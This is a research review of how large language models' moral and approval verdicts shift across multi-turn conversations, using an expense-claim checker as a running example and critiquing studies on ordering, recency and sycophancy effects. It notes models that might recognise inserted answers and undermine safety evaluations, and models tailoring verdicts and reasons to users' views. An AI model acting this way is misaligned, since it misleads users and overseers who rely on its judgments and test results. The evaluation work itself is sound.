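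Each trial in the shuffled condition should use a new random order from the 720 possible orders of the six claims, because a single fixed order could happen to nearly reproduce the climb. The gradual history would still differ from the shuffled ones in two ways. It climbs steadily, and it always puts the 33% claim just before the target, so the last step is small. In a shuffled history, any of the six claims could come just before the target. Another condition that shuffles the first five claims but keeps the 33% claim sixth would separate the effect of the steady climb from that of the small last step. If judges compare each case with a benchmark that follows recent conduct, most of any ordering effect should come from the last few claims.

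### Who writes the earlier answers

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, distinguishes static evaluation, which uses a transcript fixed in advance, from interactive tasks, in which the model's choices affect what it sees later. A scripted history is static, so every expense conversation can contain the same six verdicts of "acceptable". If the model gives its own verdicts, it may approve all six accurate claims but reject the 27% and 33% ones. The histories before the 40% claim would then differ in their verdicts as well as their cases.

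Scripted histories may contain answers the model would never have given. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, point out that many safety studies insert answers in the model's name, and that a model able to recognise this could undermine their results. Africa, Souly and colleagues, in *Prefill awareness*, found this ability inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rare in ordinary conversation. That is fairly reassuring, but drift tests are more exposed than most, because approving a 33% overcharge may look less natural than approving an accurate claim. Any reaction to the tampering would appear mainly in the gradual and shuffled conditions, where it could distort the 18-point gap. The ordering contrast is safer because both of its histories contain the same implausible approvals.

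Models may also copy the style of scripted answers. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for models that call software functions during a conversation, uses fixed reference answers as the history and warns that such copying could inflate later scores.

A compromise is to record the model's own answers and edit them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed the user's side of 2,973 finished conversations on tasks such as coding and mathematics, replacing each earlier model answer with "Acknowledged". Performance rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ran two checks that a drift test can use. Because the edit shortened the conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the original length in a subset of cases and got almost the same gain, 0.068 against 0.069. Because generating an answer a second time can change it, they also replayed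 some of one model's conversations unedited.

When the model writes its own answers, keeping only the conversations in which it approved all six claims could create a gap where none exists, because this would compare the most lenient of the gradual conversations with nearly all of the abrupt ones. Jordan had a similar problem, because models sometimes partly answered opening requests that they were supposed to refuse. Jordan kept every trial in the main analysis and used the restricted set only as a check.

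Scripted histories are better for the contrasts. A second run, in which the model gives its own answers, can then test whether the result holds in conversations that could really happen.

### Collecting the verdict

The simplest measure is to ask the model for a yes or no perhaps ten times in each condition and record the share of approvals. This works with any model but is coarse. In 88% of the comparisons that Temkit sorted by certainty, the model had given the same verdict every time in fresh conversations. A history could shift such a judgment considerably without changing any of the answers.

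The verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of one model's verdicts on highly ambiguous moral scenarios. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, then reversed the question, for example by asking whether it was a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". Half the expense trials should therefore ask whether the claim is acceptable, and half should ask whether the company should reject it, with the earlier turns worded to match.

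Token probabilities are a finer measure. A model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so a single request can show that "yes" went from 20% to 30%. But as Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) notes, many leading companies no longer give users these numbers, and models that reason before answering don't begin with a verdict. Models are also hard to compare. Researchers usually express the shift in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the general scale of these values differed considerably between versions of a model before and after the later stages of training, so the same shift may be large for one model and small for another.

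Severity ratings can detect movement far from the line between yes and no, but they can also move in the opposite direction from yes-or-no answers. In *Jagged Judges*, a user disputed the verdicts of nine models. On the same items, yes-or-no answers mostly flipped towards the stricter verdict, while ratings from 1 to 5 mostly moved towards the more permissive one. Yes-or-no answers also tended to flip at the first challenge or not at all, while ratings shifted gradually over several turns. Pushback isn't a gradual history, but a drift test that used only yes-or-no answers could plausibly find drift in the opposite direction from one that used only ratings. Ratings are also ambiguous, because a model might rate the 40% claim an 8 instead of a 7 only because it has used the low numbers for the claims before it.

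Free text comes closest to how people use chat models, but a second model has to extract the verdict from each reply. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave no instructions to judge, 21% of replies contained no verdict, compared with 2% or less in two of their structured formats. The share that blamed the narrator was 9.2%, compared with 38.2% when the model had to give a verdict first. Two people sorted the free-text replies into five verdicts and agreed on 66% of them, or 89% when the only question was whether the narrator was at fault.

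The grading model's input should include only the target case and the reply, because a grader given the whole conversation could drift along with the model it was grading. Jordan used two graders from other companies, withheld the earlier turns and the condition from both, and counted a request as granted only when both agreed.

A sensible default is to ask a yes-or-no question in both wordings as the main measure and collect severity ratings in separate conversations, because the first answer would otherwise become part of the history for the second. The format must also stay the same in every condition. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, compared with 8.3% when they asked again in the same format.

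### Missing verdicts and cases that can't move

If a model approves the 40% claim 2% of the time with no history, an abrupt history can lower approval by at most 2 points, so contrast is almost undetectable. Assimilation is also hard to detect, because the shift in log-odds that raises approval from 20% to 30% raises it from 2% to only 3.4%. Finding no drift on cases like this is therefore very little evidence that the model doesn't drift. The same problem arises near 100%. Jordan found one model at its ceiling on 26 of 60 requests with no history.

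Borderline cases make it easier for the verdict to change, but they also make the model look less stable than it is on ordinary cases. *Jagged Judges* checked this on one dataset and found that verdicts changed 5 to 13 points less often in an unselected sample under most kinds of pressure. The best solution is to use targets at several levels, such as 30, 40 and 60% padding, and report each level separately.

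Selecting cases also makes the screening rate unusable as a baseline. Jordan picked out requests that models sometimes granted and sometimes refused. Models granted these requests 42.3% of the time in the screening samples but 23.1% of the time in new samples under the same conditions, because some requests had been selected by chance. An experimenter who used the screening rate as the no-history baseline would have measured a 19-point drop even if conversation history had no effect. Experimenters therefore have to rerun the no-history condition alongside the others after choosing the cases.

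Some answers will be impossible to classify, and their share may differ between histories. Temkit's parser failed on 9.7% of answers with no history but on only 6.3% after a run of mostly "no" verdicts. Temkit reports an overall effect of 0.17 standard deviations, which falls to 0.025 if every missing answer is assumed to go against the effect and rises to 0.32 under the opposite assumption. Bounds like these are easy to calculate, and for a small effect they can be wider than the sampling error.

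A refusal to judge differs from an unreadable answer because it may be a response to the history. After several padded claims, a model might decline to rule on the 40% one and suggest an audit. Suppose it approves in 30 of 100 conversations, rejects in 50 and declines in 20. Approval is then 30% of all conversations but 37.5% of the 80 verdicts. If the model never declines in the no-history condition, the 37.5% figure exaggerates the drift. Reporting the shares of approvals, rejections and refusals avoids having to choose between the two figures.

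### How many cases

The ordering effect for a set of $n$ target cases, each with its own ladder, is the average of the differences within each case:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_{G,i} - p_{S,i}\right)$$

Its standard error has two sources:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + v/r}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true differences between cases, $v$ is the random variation in single yes-or-no answers, and $r$ is the number of samples per case in each condition. More samples shrink only the second term. With 40 cases, a $\sigma$ of 25 points and approval rates like those in the example, the standard error is at most about 11 points with one sample per case and 5 with ten. With a hundred it is about 4.1, and no number of samples would bring it below $25/\sqrt{40}$, or just under 4.

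A standard error of 4 points gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the 18-point gap, but not to distinguish the 2-point ordering effect from zero. Detecting a 2-point effect with 80% probability would take about 1,200 cases.

The standard deviation of 25 points is realistic for some effects. On eight of Jordan's nine models, the standard deviation between requests was 25 to 36 points. With 60 requests, taking ten samples of each instead of one narrowed the margin of error for Claude Opus 5 only from 12.9 points to 8.6. On the ninth model, where the technique made no difference on average, the standard deviation was 7 points. If an ordering effect varied that little, about 100 heavily sampled cases could be enough to detect a 2-point difference. A pilot study would show whether the standard deviation for an ordering effect is closer to 25 points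 or 7.

Forty expense claims that differ only in names and dates are practically one case, so the forty cases need to cover different kinds of conduct, such as padded expenses, copied coursework and skipped safety checks. The analysis should also resample whole cases when it calculates the uncertainty, because treating every reply as independent would repeat the mistake in the penny-jar tests.

### Sensitivity and criterion

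If approval of unacceptable cases rises, the model may have become more lenient in general or worse at telling acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. To distinguish these, the test needs a second set of target cases that really are mild, such as a taxi fare rounded up by a few cents where the policy allows it. These go at the end of the same histories, in separate conversations.

*Signal-detection theory* offers a simple model of the judge. Each case produces a perceived severity, with some random variation, and the judge approves if that severity falls below a limit, the *criterion*. Let $H$ be the share of mild cases that the model approves and $F$ the share of unacceptable ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.975)$ is about 1.96. The standard formulas, which Dong and colleagues apply to decisions about using tools,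 are:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*Sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between the average perceived severities of the two kinds of case, in units of their spread. The number $c$ is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. Because approvals are the responses counted, a more negative $c$ means a more lenient judge.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gradual history raises approval of mild cases from 95% to 98% and approval of unacceptable cases from 10% to 25%.

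| | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.645 | −1.282 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Gradual history | 2.054 | −0.674 | 2.73 | −0.69 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, while the criterion moves half a unit towards leniency. The model still separates the two kinds of case almost as well as before, but it accepts more severe conduct. Accuracy alone can't show this shift. In a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found two models with almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), although one rarely called the tool even when it should have and the other called it most of the time, often unnecessarily.

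The small fall in $d'$ may not be real either. The formulas assume that perceived severity varies equally for mild and unacceptable cases. If it does, plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ as only the criterion moves gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found slopes below 1 in all of them, the lowest being 0.52. The line through the table's two rows has a slope of 0.67, so a change of criterion alone could account for the whole fall from 2.93 to 2.73. Approval rates near 100% also make $d'$ unstable. In 100 trials, one more or one fewer rejected mild case would move it by about 0.2.

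A shift in the criterion shows where the change happened but not why. In *Represented but misread*, models had to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, mainly changed the criterion, which moved towards "AI" in every comparison where it moved. A reasonable judge would do the same with that information. Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion also reflects every other bias in the response, including a preference for one answer word. A higher reference point for padding, a habit of writing "acceptable" and a tendency to please the employee could each lower $c$ from −0.18 to −0.69. To separate the first two explanations, an experimenter has to vary the earlier cases and the earlier verdicts independently.

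## What a run of earlier verdicts does to the next verdict

In several experiments, a model judged a series of separate items in one conversation, as the expense checker does. These experiments show whether earlier verdicts change the next one and how many earlier verdicts it takes to change it, but none of them compares a gradual history with an abrupt one.

Temkit ran the largest of these studies, collecting 84,088 answers from 12 models. The models judged 63 items, deciding whether a piece of code was ready for production, an online comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy, so "yes" always meant approval. Each model judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgments of other items. Temkit scripted those earlier verdicts to be 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The scripted verdicts were correct, so a history of mostly "no" verdicts contained mostly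 bad items.

Temkit repeated each condition ten times and compared the most common answers. The history changed the most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons overall, with rates of about 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Repeated fresh answers to the same item agreed 96.9% of the time on average, so chance probably explains only a small part of these changes. Temkit did not give people the same histories, so it's unknown whether human reviewers would be steadier.

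### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit's headline result is an average shift of 5.4 percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations, which the paper describes as conformity to the earlier verdicts. The paper's own formula gives a different picture. It scores each comparison as

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{no history})$$

where $r^*$ is the answer that dominates the history. A model that conforms should therefore get a positive score, but the average is negative.

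| History | Average score | Meaning under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | "No" falls by 11.3 points, so approval rises |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" rises by 5.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | Undefined, because neither answer dominates |

Temkit reads the first row as a move towards "no". That would be right, and the whole table would fit the paper's account, if every score measured the change in "yes" answers, but the paper's worked examples show that not every score does. In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" It rejected the comment ten times out of ten in fresh conversations and approved it ten times out of ten after a mostly negative history. Temkit scores this change as −1, whereas a score based on "yes" answers would be +1, and in that passage correctly describes it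 as a shift away from the history.

The token probabilities support the same conclusion. On the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 13% with no history, and that probability rose after both the mostly negative and the mostly positive histories. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the probability started at 14% and also rose in both cases.

The evenly split histories probably raised approval too. They produced scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama on the code items, where "yes" started at about 13% and so couldn't have fallen by 30 or 45 points. Temkit also says that histories of factual questions moved these two models towards "no", but that direction is probably reversed as well.

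Any run of judgments probably made the models more lenient on average, with a run of approvals doing so least. Approval would then have risen by about 11 points after mostly rejections, 10 after a balanced history and 5 after mostly approvals. That ordering looks like contrast added to a general effect of having judged other items first. This is an inference from summary figures, and anyone who needs the direction of the effect can recompute it from the raw answers, which Temkit has published. Until someone does, the study is poor evidence that models conform to their earlier verdicts. The project's code page still summarises an earlier version of the results as "Assimilation, not contrast", but the current paper reports some of each.

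The size of the average shift is also uncertain, partly because of the unreadable answers. For comments, the domain closest to moral judgment, the estimate is −0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to +0.01 when the analysis resamples whole items. The interval includes zero, so there may be no average shift. Even then, many verdicts could still have changed, because rises and falls can cancel out in an average.

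Temkit also reports that negative histories have a stronger pull than positive ones. For the same items, the average shift in either direction was 16.9 points after mostly "no" verdicts and 11.1 after mostly "yes" verdicts, a ratio of 1.52. The difference in size is well supported, but "pull" is probably the wrong word for it.

### Uncertain items and clearly bad ones

The shift was largest on items where the model's fresh verdicts varied. It was 0.36 standard deviations on the most uncertain items, compared with 0.15 on items that got the same fresh verdict every time. The correlation between uncertainty and the absolute size of the shift was 0.47. Temkit's labels were a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. In 79% of the comparisons involving an "ambiguous" item, the model had given the same fresh verdict every time. Finding the items most prone to shift requires asking the model repeatedly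 or looking at its token probabilities.

One combination in Temkit's data resembles an abrupt history. A model approves a run of items that are mostly sound, then judges one that is plainly bad. The coefficients of Temkit's regression give the estimated shift for this combination:

$$-0.161 + 0.200 + 0.160 - 0.196 = 0.003$$

Approval of clearly bad items rose by about 0.3 points, compared with an estimated 3.9 points for ambiguous items after the same kind of history.

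This result is only slightly reassuring, because the models' verdicts were very unlikely to change anyway. In about 98% of the comparisons involving a clearly bad item, the model had given the same verdict in every fresh conversation. The earlier approvals were also correct, so the result doesn't show what happens in a conversation where the model has already accepted a 33% overcharge.

### Contrast and carry-over in other tests

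Work on search engines offers a clearer case of contrast. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to score, from 0 to 3, how well short passages answered a query, such as how long a flea's life cycle is. The target passages, which all had an official score of 2, came after four or eight passages that were either all irrelevant (official score 0) or all excellent (official score 3). People who do this work tend to score later passages higher when the earlier ones were poor, an effect known as *threshold priming*.

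GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models also gave the target passages lower scores after excellent ones. The larger Llama 2 model did so only in the shortest batches. When eight passages came before eight targets, it scored the targets slightly higher after excellent passages, so the paper's summary that the effect appeared regardless of model is too strong. If judgments of severity work like judgments of relevance, a 40% claim should look worse after accurate claims, a contrast effect that range-frequency theory also predicts.

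Chen and colleagues put all the passages in one prompt, so each model had read the later ones before it scored the first. In a conversation with separate turns, a model judges each item before it sees the next. The four models they tested are also several generations old.

Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) studied university admissions, among other decisions, and found instead that models carry earlier decisions forward, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise it in *Judged in Company*. The original test varied the order of the decisions, so it is hard to separate the influence of an earlier applicant from that of the verdict on that applicant. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) adapted the test by putting student A's profile, with a decision to admit or reject, before student B's. A design like this can change the verdict on student A while keeping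 the profile the same.

An earlier verdict on the same item also tends to pull the new one towards it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The prompt also changed in other ways, so the earlier score may not explain the whole drop.

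The expense checker would be in this position if an employee resubmitted a rejected claim with the old verdict attached. Judging a seventh claim after six others is a different problem, but both could occur in the same workflow. The old verdict might then make approval less likely while the other claims in the conversation made it more likely.

### Judgments of responsibility and harm

Few newer tests of this kind use moral questions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 19 configurations of 12 models scenarios in which two patients need the same scarce treatment. One has no history of harmful behaviour, and the other drank heavily, smoked, used drugs or ate badly. The model rated how responsible the second patient was and, in some versions, chose who should get the treatment. In the main experiment, each model worked through many of these scenarios in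 one conversation, as human participants had. Hosseini and colleagues then asked each question again in a separate prompt.

| Measure | Asked alone | In one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour (1 to 5) | About 4.0 | About 4.4 |
| Choice to allocate the treatment at random | 64% | 83% |

Ratings of responsibility for the illness were also slightly higher in the conversation, by 0.21 points, while ratings of responsibility for losing the treatment were 0.15 points lower. No model moved in a consistent direction across all the questions, so the conversation didn't make the models generally harsher or more lenient.

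The change in allocation is the largest of these effects. Random allocation was already the most common choice, and it became more common when the model could see its earlier choices. The model might have copied those choices or decided that similar pairs of patients should get similar treatment. Seeing the separate questions about the same patient could also have contributed, because the fresh prompts removed those along with the other scenarios. Hosseini and colleagues ran the comparison to check that their main findings did not depend on the format, which didn't require separating these causes.

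Xie and Alanwar found that when a model grades the harmfulness of many social-media comments in one prompt, its verdict on each comment depends on the text of the other comments and on the verdicts it has already written. Their batches were random, so the comments don't get steadily more severe here either.

### What five turns can reveal about escalation

Temkit found almost no difference between 5 earlier judgments and 50. The fitted trend amounts to about 0.2 percentage points over the additional 45 turns. Neither the mostly positive nor the mostly negative histories showed a clear trend, so opposite trends don't seem to be cancelling out. The evenly split histories did show a small one. Temkit didn't test histories shorter than five turns, so the full effect could already be present after one.

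An effect that is complete within five turns doesn't look like slow erosion. If every approval wore the model's standard down a little further, 50 approvals should do more than five. The moving-benchmark model, in which $\lambda$ sets how quickly the benchmark follows recent cases, makes this more precise. If the cases stay at about the same level, then after $n$ of them the benchmark has covered this share of the distance:

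$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the benchmark has covered 41% of the distance after five cases and more than 99% after 50, so the effect should more than double between five and 50 cases. Temkit's results don't fit that prediction, but they do fit a $\lambda$ of 0.5, at which the benchmark has covered 97% of the distance after five cases and the remaining 45 add almost nothing.

A benchmark that updates quickly is also the kind that small steps can move furthest. In the expense ladder, claims rise from 0 to 33% before the 40% target. If the benchmark starts at zero and $\lambda$ is 0.5, it reaches about 27% by the time the target arrives, so the 40% claim is only 13 points above it. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, it reaches only 9%, and the gap is 31 points. After the abrupt history, the gap is 40 points in both cases. Early saturation is therefore evidence against slow erosion, but it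 is consistent with a judge who compares each case with the last few, and a gradual history could strongly influence that judge.

One experiment in Temkit seems to count against the idea that models rely mainly on recent cases. It placed five negatively weighted turns at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout, with balanced judgments in the other 45. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B then judged the code items, and the average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively. A judge who relied on recent cases should have reacted clearly more when the five turns came last. Temkit concludes that any five biased turns are enough to shift later judgments, wherever they occur.

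But the evenly split histories give a reason to doubt this. After 50 balanced turns with no such block, the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, an average of about −0.38. If Temkit scored both experiments the same way, the five negative turns had no measurable effect beyond that of the balanced conversation around them. In that case, their position could hardly have mattered, and the experiment can't show whether the models weigh recent cases more heavily or weigh all cases equally.

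The larger obstacle is that Temkit varied the share of "yes" and "no" verdicts, while a test of gradualness has to hold that share constant. In the scripted expense conversations, the gradual and abrupt histories each contain six verdicts of "acceptable", so they are identical on Temkit's variable. They differ in how bad the approved claims were and in the order of those claims, and Temkit changed neither independently of the verdicts. A flat line from 5 to 50 turns would therefore be equally compatible with a large gap between the gradual and abrupt histories and with no gap.

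Results on repeated pressure also suggest that the plateau may not extend to escalating cases. In *Jagged Judges*, a user disputes the model's verdict on a single item for ten turns. Repeating the same mild objection had almost no further effect after the second turn. When another model wrote a new argument each time, adapted to the conversation so far, the share of verdicts that survived fell from about 80% after the first turn to about 50% by the tenth. Arguing about one item is only loosely comparable with judging a series of claims, but the results show that an effect can level off when each turn repeats the last and keep growing when each turn adds something new. Temkit's longer histories mostly added more of the same, while each claim in an escalating series is worse than any before it.

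### Fresh conversations and balanced ones

Temkit's advice to open a fresh conversation for each item applies whichever way the verdicts shift. Because this costs more, Temkit suggests starting with decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences and items the model is unsure about. At the 15.3% rate, a company that reviewed 10,000 items in long conversations would get a different answer on about 1,500 of them, though the rate on its own material could be much higher or lower.

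Where separate conversations are impractical, Temkit recommends mixing items that should pass with items that should fail. The evidence for mixing is weaker. Three small models judged the items both in mixed order and in the sorted order described earlier. Mixing removed the rise in rejections, but much of that rise came from the sorting. Relative to fresh verdicts, scores averaged −0.116 in the mixed order and −0.015 in the sorted order. The sorted average may be close to zero because opposite shifts at the start and end of the series cancelled out, but the mixed conversations didn't reproduce the verdicts the models gave to each item alone.

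## Moral dilemmas that unfold over several turns

No published study appears to have compared a model's moral verdicts on the same unacceptable case when the conversation reaches it gradually and when it reaches it abruptly, whether the effect is called a slippery slope, incremental escalation, a shifting baseline or ethical erosion. The closest studies each have part of this design. One makes a moral problem harder from turn to turn, while others keep the problem the same and change its context.

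### Five steps of rising pressure

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, built 3,302 stories that each present a model with five dilemmas in a row. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 stories from a list of everyday moral norms, and the researchers filtered them by hand to get the final set. They took the idea partly from slippery-slope arguments and partly from moral disengagement, the theory that Welsh and colleagues used to explain escalating cheating. Each story had to open with a conflict between two values, then over the next three steps change circumstances such as people's roles or power, and finish with urgency or a crisis.

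In one story, "you" are short of money and find a wallet full of cash. A stranger demands it. Someone else then claims the cash was for a child's medical treatment, but the name on the ID doesn't match. That person threatens you, and finally a police officer orders you to hand the wallet over. At each step, the model picks one of two actions. From the second step on, its prompt also contains the earlier steps and its choices.

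To compare choices across stories, Wu and colleagues labelled every action with one of six values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. The values come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about morally. Three models assigned the labels by majority vote, and people settled the few cases without a majority. When 12 graduate students checked a sample, they agreed with about 80% of the labels. A model's preference score for a value is based on how often the model chose an action with that label when one was available. The score runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means the model chose such an action half the time.

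Nine models took the test. These are some of the changes that Wu and colleagues highlight as the dilemmas intensified:

| Model | Value | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fairness | +0.026 | +0.182 |
| GPT-4o | Liberty | −0.232 | −0.164 |
| GLM-4-Air | Loyalty | −0.232 | −0.314 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sanctity | +0.020 | −0.083 |

Gemini's rate of choosing the fairness option, for instance, rose from about 53% to about 68%. The score for care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 in every model at every step. Wu and colleagues conclude that models keep the direction of their preferences and change only the strength, although Claude's score for sanctity changed sign.

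These changes aren't evidence of drift, because the dilemma changes at each step. The wallet story begins with whether to keep a stranger's money and ends with whether to trust a police officer. A model given each step in a fresh conversation could show the same rise in fairness, simply because the fairness option was more often the better one in the later steps.

The wallet story also doesn't escalate in the way a test of drift needs. The pressure on the person deciding rises, but the acts don't get worse. Handing a wallet to the police, for example, is no worse than pocketing the cash. The equivalent for the expense checker would be a series of equally padded claims from an employee who makes increasingly serious threats.

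Wu and colleagues did run a no-history condition, in which the model saw each step alone. In that condition, models made short-term choices that favoured care and did not fit together well across steps. When models saw the history, their values adapted but stayed coherent. When they saw all five steps at once, they tended to stick rigidly to a single principle. Wu and colleagues give no figures for these comparisons, so the size of any effect is unknown. None of the three versions has an abrupt history.

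Figures would be of limited help because the later steps don't make sense alone. The last step of the wallet story mentions "the aggressive person" without explaining who that is or where the wallet came from. Removing the history therefore removes facts the model needs, so a different choice might be a reasonable response to missing information.

The script also stays the same whatever the model chooses. The third step begins with you deciding to find the owner, even if the model decided to keep the money. The fourth begins with you refusing to hand the wallet over, even if the model has just handed it over. The model's choices can therefore contradict the story, which makes it hard to tell whether earlier choices influenced later ones.

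Wu and colleagues go further and argue that models lack stable moral principles, because their preferences are not always transitive. Their main example doesn't show this. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% and care over fairness 52%, which is a consistent ranking, though the last margin is narrow. When the choices are labelled using Schwartz's theory of ten basic values instead, three models' preferences do form cycles. GLM-4-Air, for example, preferred self-direction to conformity, conformity to stimulation, and stimulation to self-direction. But each pair of values comes from different stories, so a judge with steady principles could also produce such a cycle if the details of the stories differed enough.

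### The same dilemma in a different order

Tennant and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided the problem of the changing dilemma by keeping the facts of each dilemma the same while they varied the conversation. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about risky situations that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma has one reason for an action and one against it. In one, a user with a small budget is at a dollar store buying supplies for a charity event. The cheap goods would let the event go ahead, but they come from sweatshops.

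The user gave the two reasons in either order, in one message or in two turns with a reply from the model in between. The user favoured the action, opposed it or expressed no view. Some conversations had an extra turn with a relevant new fact or small talk, either of which could be in capital letters. These variations make 60 versions of each dilemma, for a total of 48,000 conversations across four models. Every conversation ended with a request for advice, such as "So what do I do?"

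The models answered in their own words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each answer from −1 (firmly against the action) to 1 (firmly for it). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

The table compares the odds of a more favourable rating, calculated from the published coefficients. A value of 1 means no difference.

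| Model | Reason for the action came last, separate turns | Reason for the action came last, one message | User favoured the action rather than opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.55 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

When the reasons came in separate turns, all four models gave more weight to the second one (a *recency effect*). When both reasons came in one message, their order had no significant effect on any model. A model advising the charity organiser would be more likely to recommend the dollar store if the organiser mentioned the sweatshops first and the budget a turn later.

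Spreading the reasons over two turns did not make the models generally more or less favourable to the action. When the reason against it came second, all four were less favourable than when they read both reasons together. When the reason for it came second, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 were more favourable, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude changed little.

Changing the order switched the recommendation from "do it" to "don't", or the reverse, in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, with Gemini 2.5 highest at 22.3%. Spreading the reasons over turns switched it in 10% to 24%. Some of these switches are probably random. Tennant and colleagues set the models to their least variable mode but ran each conversation only once, and long answers can still differ between identical runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated identical prompts and found that several percent of verdicts changed. Random variation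 wouldn't favour the second reason in all four models, so the recency effect is well supported, but order probably caused fewer switches than were counted.

These dilemmas were also chosen because reasonable people could disagree about them. A clearly padded expense claim should be harder to move.

In the two-turn version, the model has already given advice based on the first reason, and that advice is still in the transcript when the second reason is presented. The recency effect therefore means that the second reason outweighed both the first reason and any pull from the earlier advice. If models mainly stayed consistent with their earlier answers, the first reason would have had more influence.

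Part of the effect could be sycophancy. A user who objects after hearing the advice may seem to be arguing against it, and Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the order of reasons can hint at what the user wants. An experiment could rule this out by having a third party supply the reasons, for instance in two documents that the user forwards without comment.

The recency effect also makes it more plausible that models give extra weight to the latest *case*, as they would if their benchmark updated quickly. Temkit's experiment could not settle whether they do. But the recency effect involves two arguments about one decision, which a model has to combine to answer, whereas it could judge each expense claim in a series without looking at the others.

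### What the user thinks

When the user had a view, the experimenters replaced the model's first reply with "Well, what do you think you should do?" The user then said that they should, or should not, take the action. Conversations without a stated view lacked this exchange, so the cleanest comparison is between users who favoured the action and users who opposed it, as in the last column of the table.

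GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models moved towards the user's view, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points (2% to 6.5% of the full scale) compared with conversations in which the user stated no view, though the rating on a single dilemma could move by as much as 1.5 points. Relevant new facts had a much larger average effect, up to 0.66 points on the everyday dilemmas, so the models were not just agreeing with whatever the user said.

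Claude showed no significant shift towards the user. On the AI-risk dilemmas, it seemed to move away from users who opposed the action. This shift was not significant in the main analysis, but that analysis pooled both kinds of dilemma, so opposite shifts could have cancelled out.

Tennant and colleagues use the term *moral deliberative sycophancy* for a model's tailoring of both its verdict and its reasons to the user. The user receives what looks like careful, independent support for a conclusion they already held, but the same model would have produced an equally good defense of the opposite conclusion for a user who held that one. Detecting this requires comparing the model's responses to users with opposing views.

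Tennant and colleagues looked for tailored reasons by having a model flag language that seemed to rationalise the user's view. One flagged answer, from Gemini 3.1, explained why the time pressure freed the charity organiser from guilt about sweatshops. Such language was more common when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply, and in the models whose verdicts moved most. The evidence that models tailor their reasons is still weaker than the evidence that their verdicts shift, because the flagged language also appeared when the user had stated no view. The flag therefore picks up a more general habit of making users feel comfortable with a decision.

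If a single sentence of opinion slightly shifts the judgments of three of these models, a series of padded claims from one employee might do the same, even if no one states an opinion. Having a neutral manager forward the claims would remove most of that influence.

One of the example conversations shows how a visible history could also work against the user. A guest at a resort asks Claude whether to expose unethical practices by the management, then adds that the management is exploiting local people. In the next turn, the guest says that there is no phone signal, armed guards search everyone's devices and the ferry leaves in two hours, and suggests that it would surely be best to drop the idea. Claude advises the guest to stay safe but to report the resort after getting home, and it objects to the direction of the conversation: "Each round of this conversation has escalated constraints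 to justify inaction."

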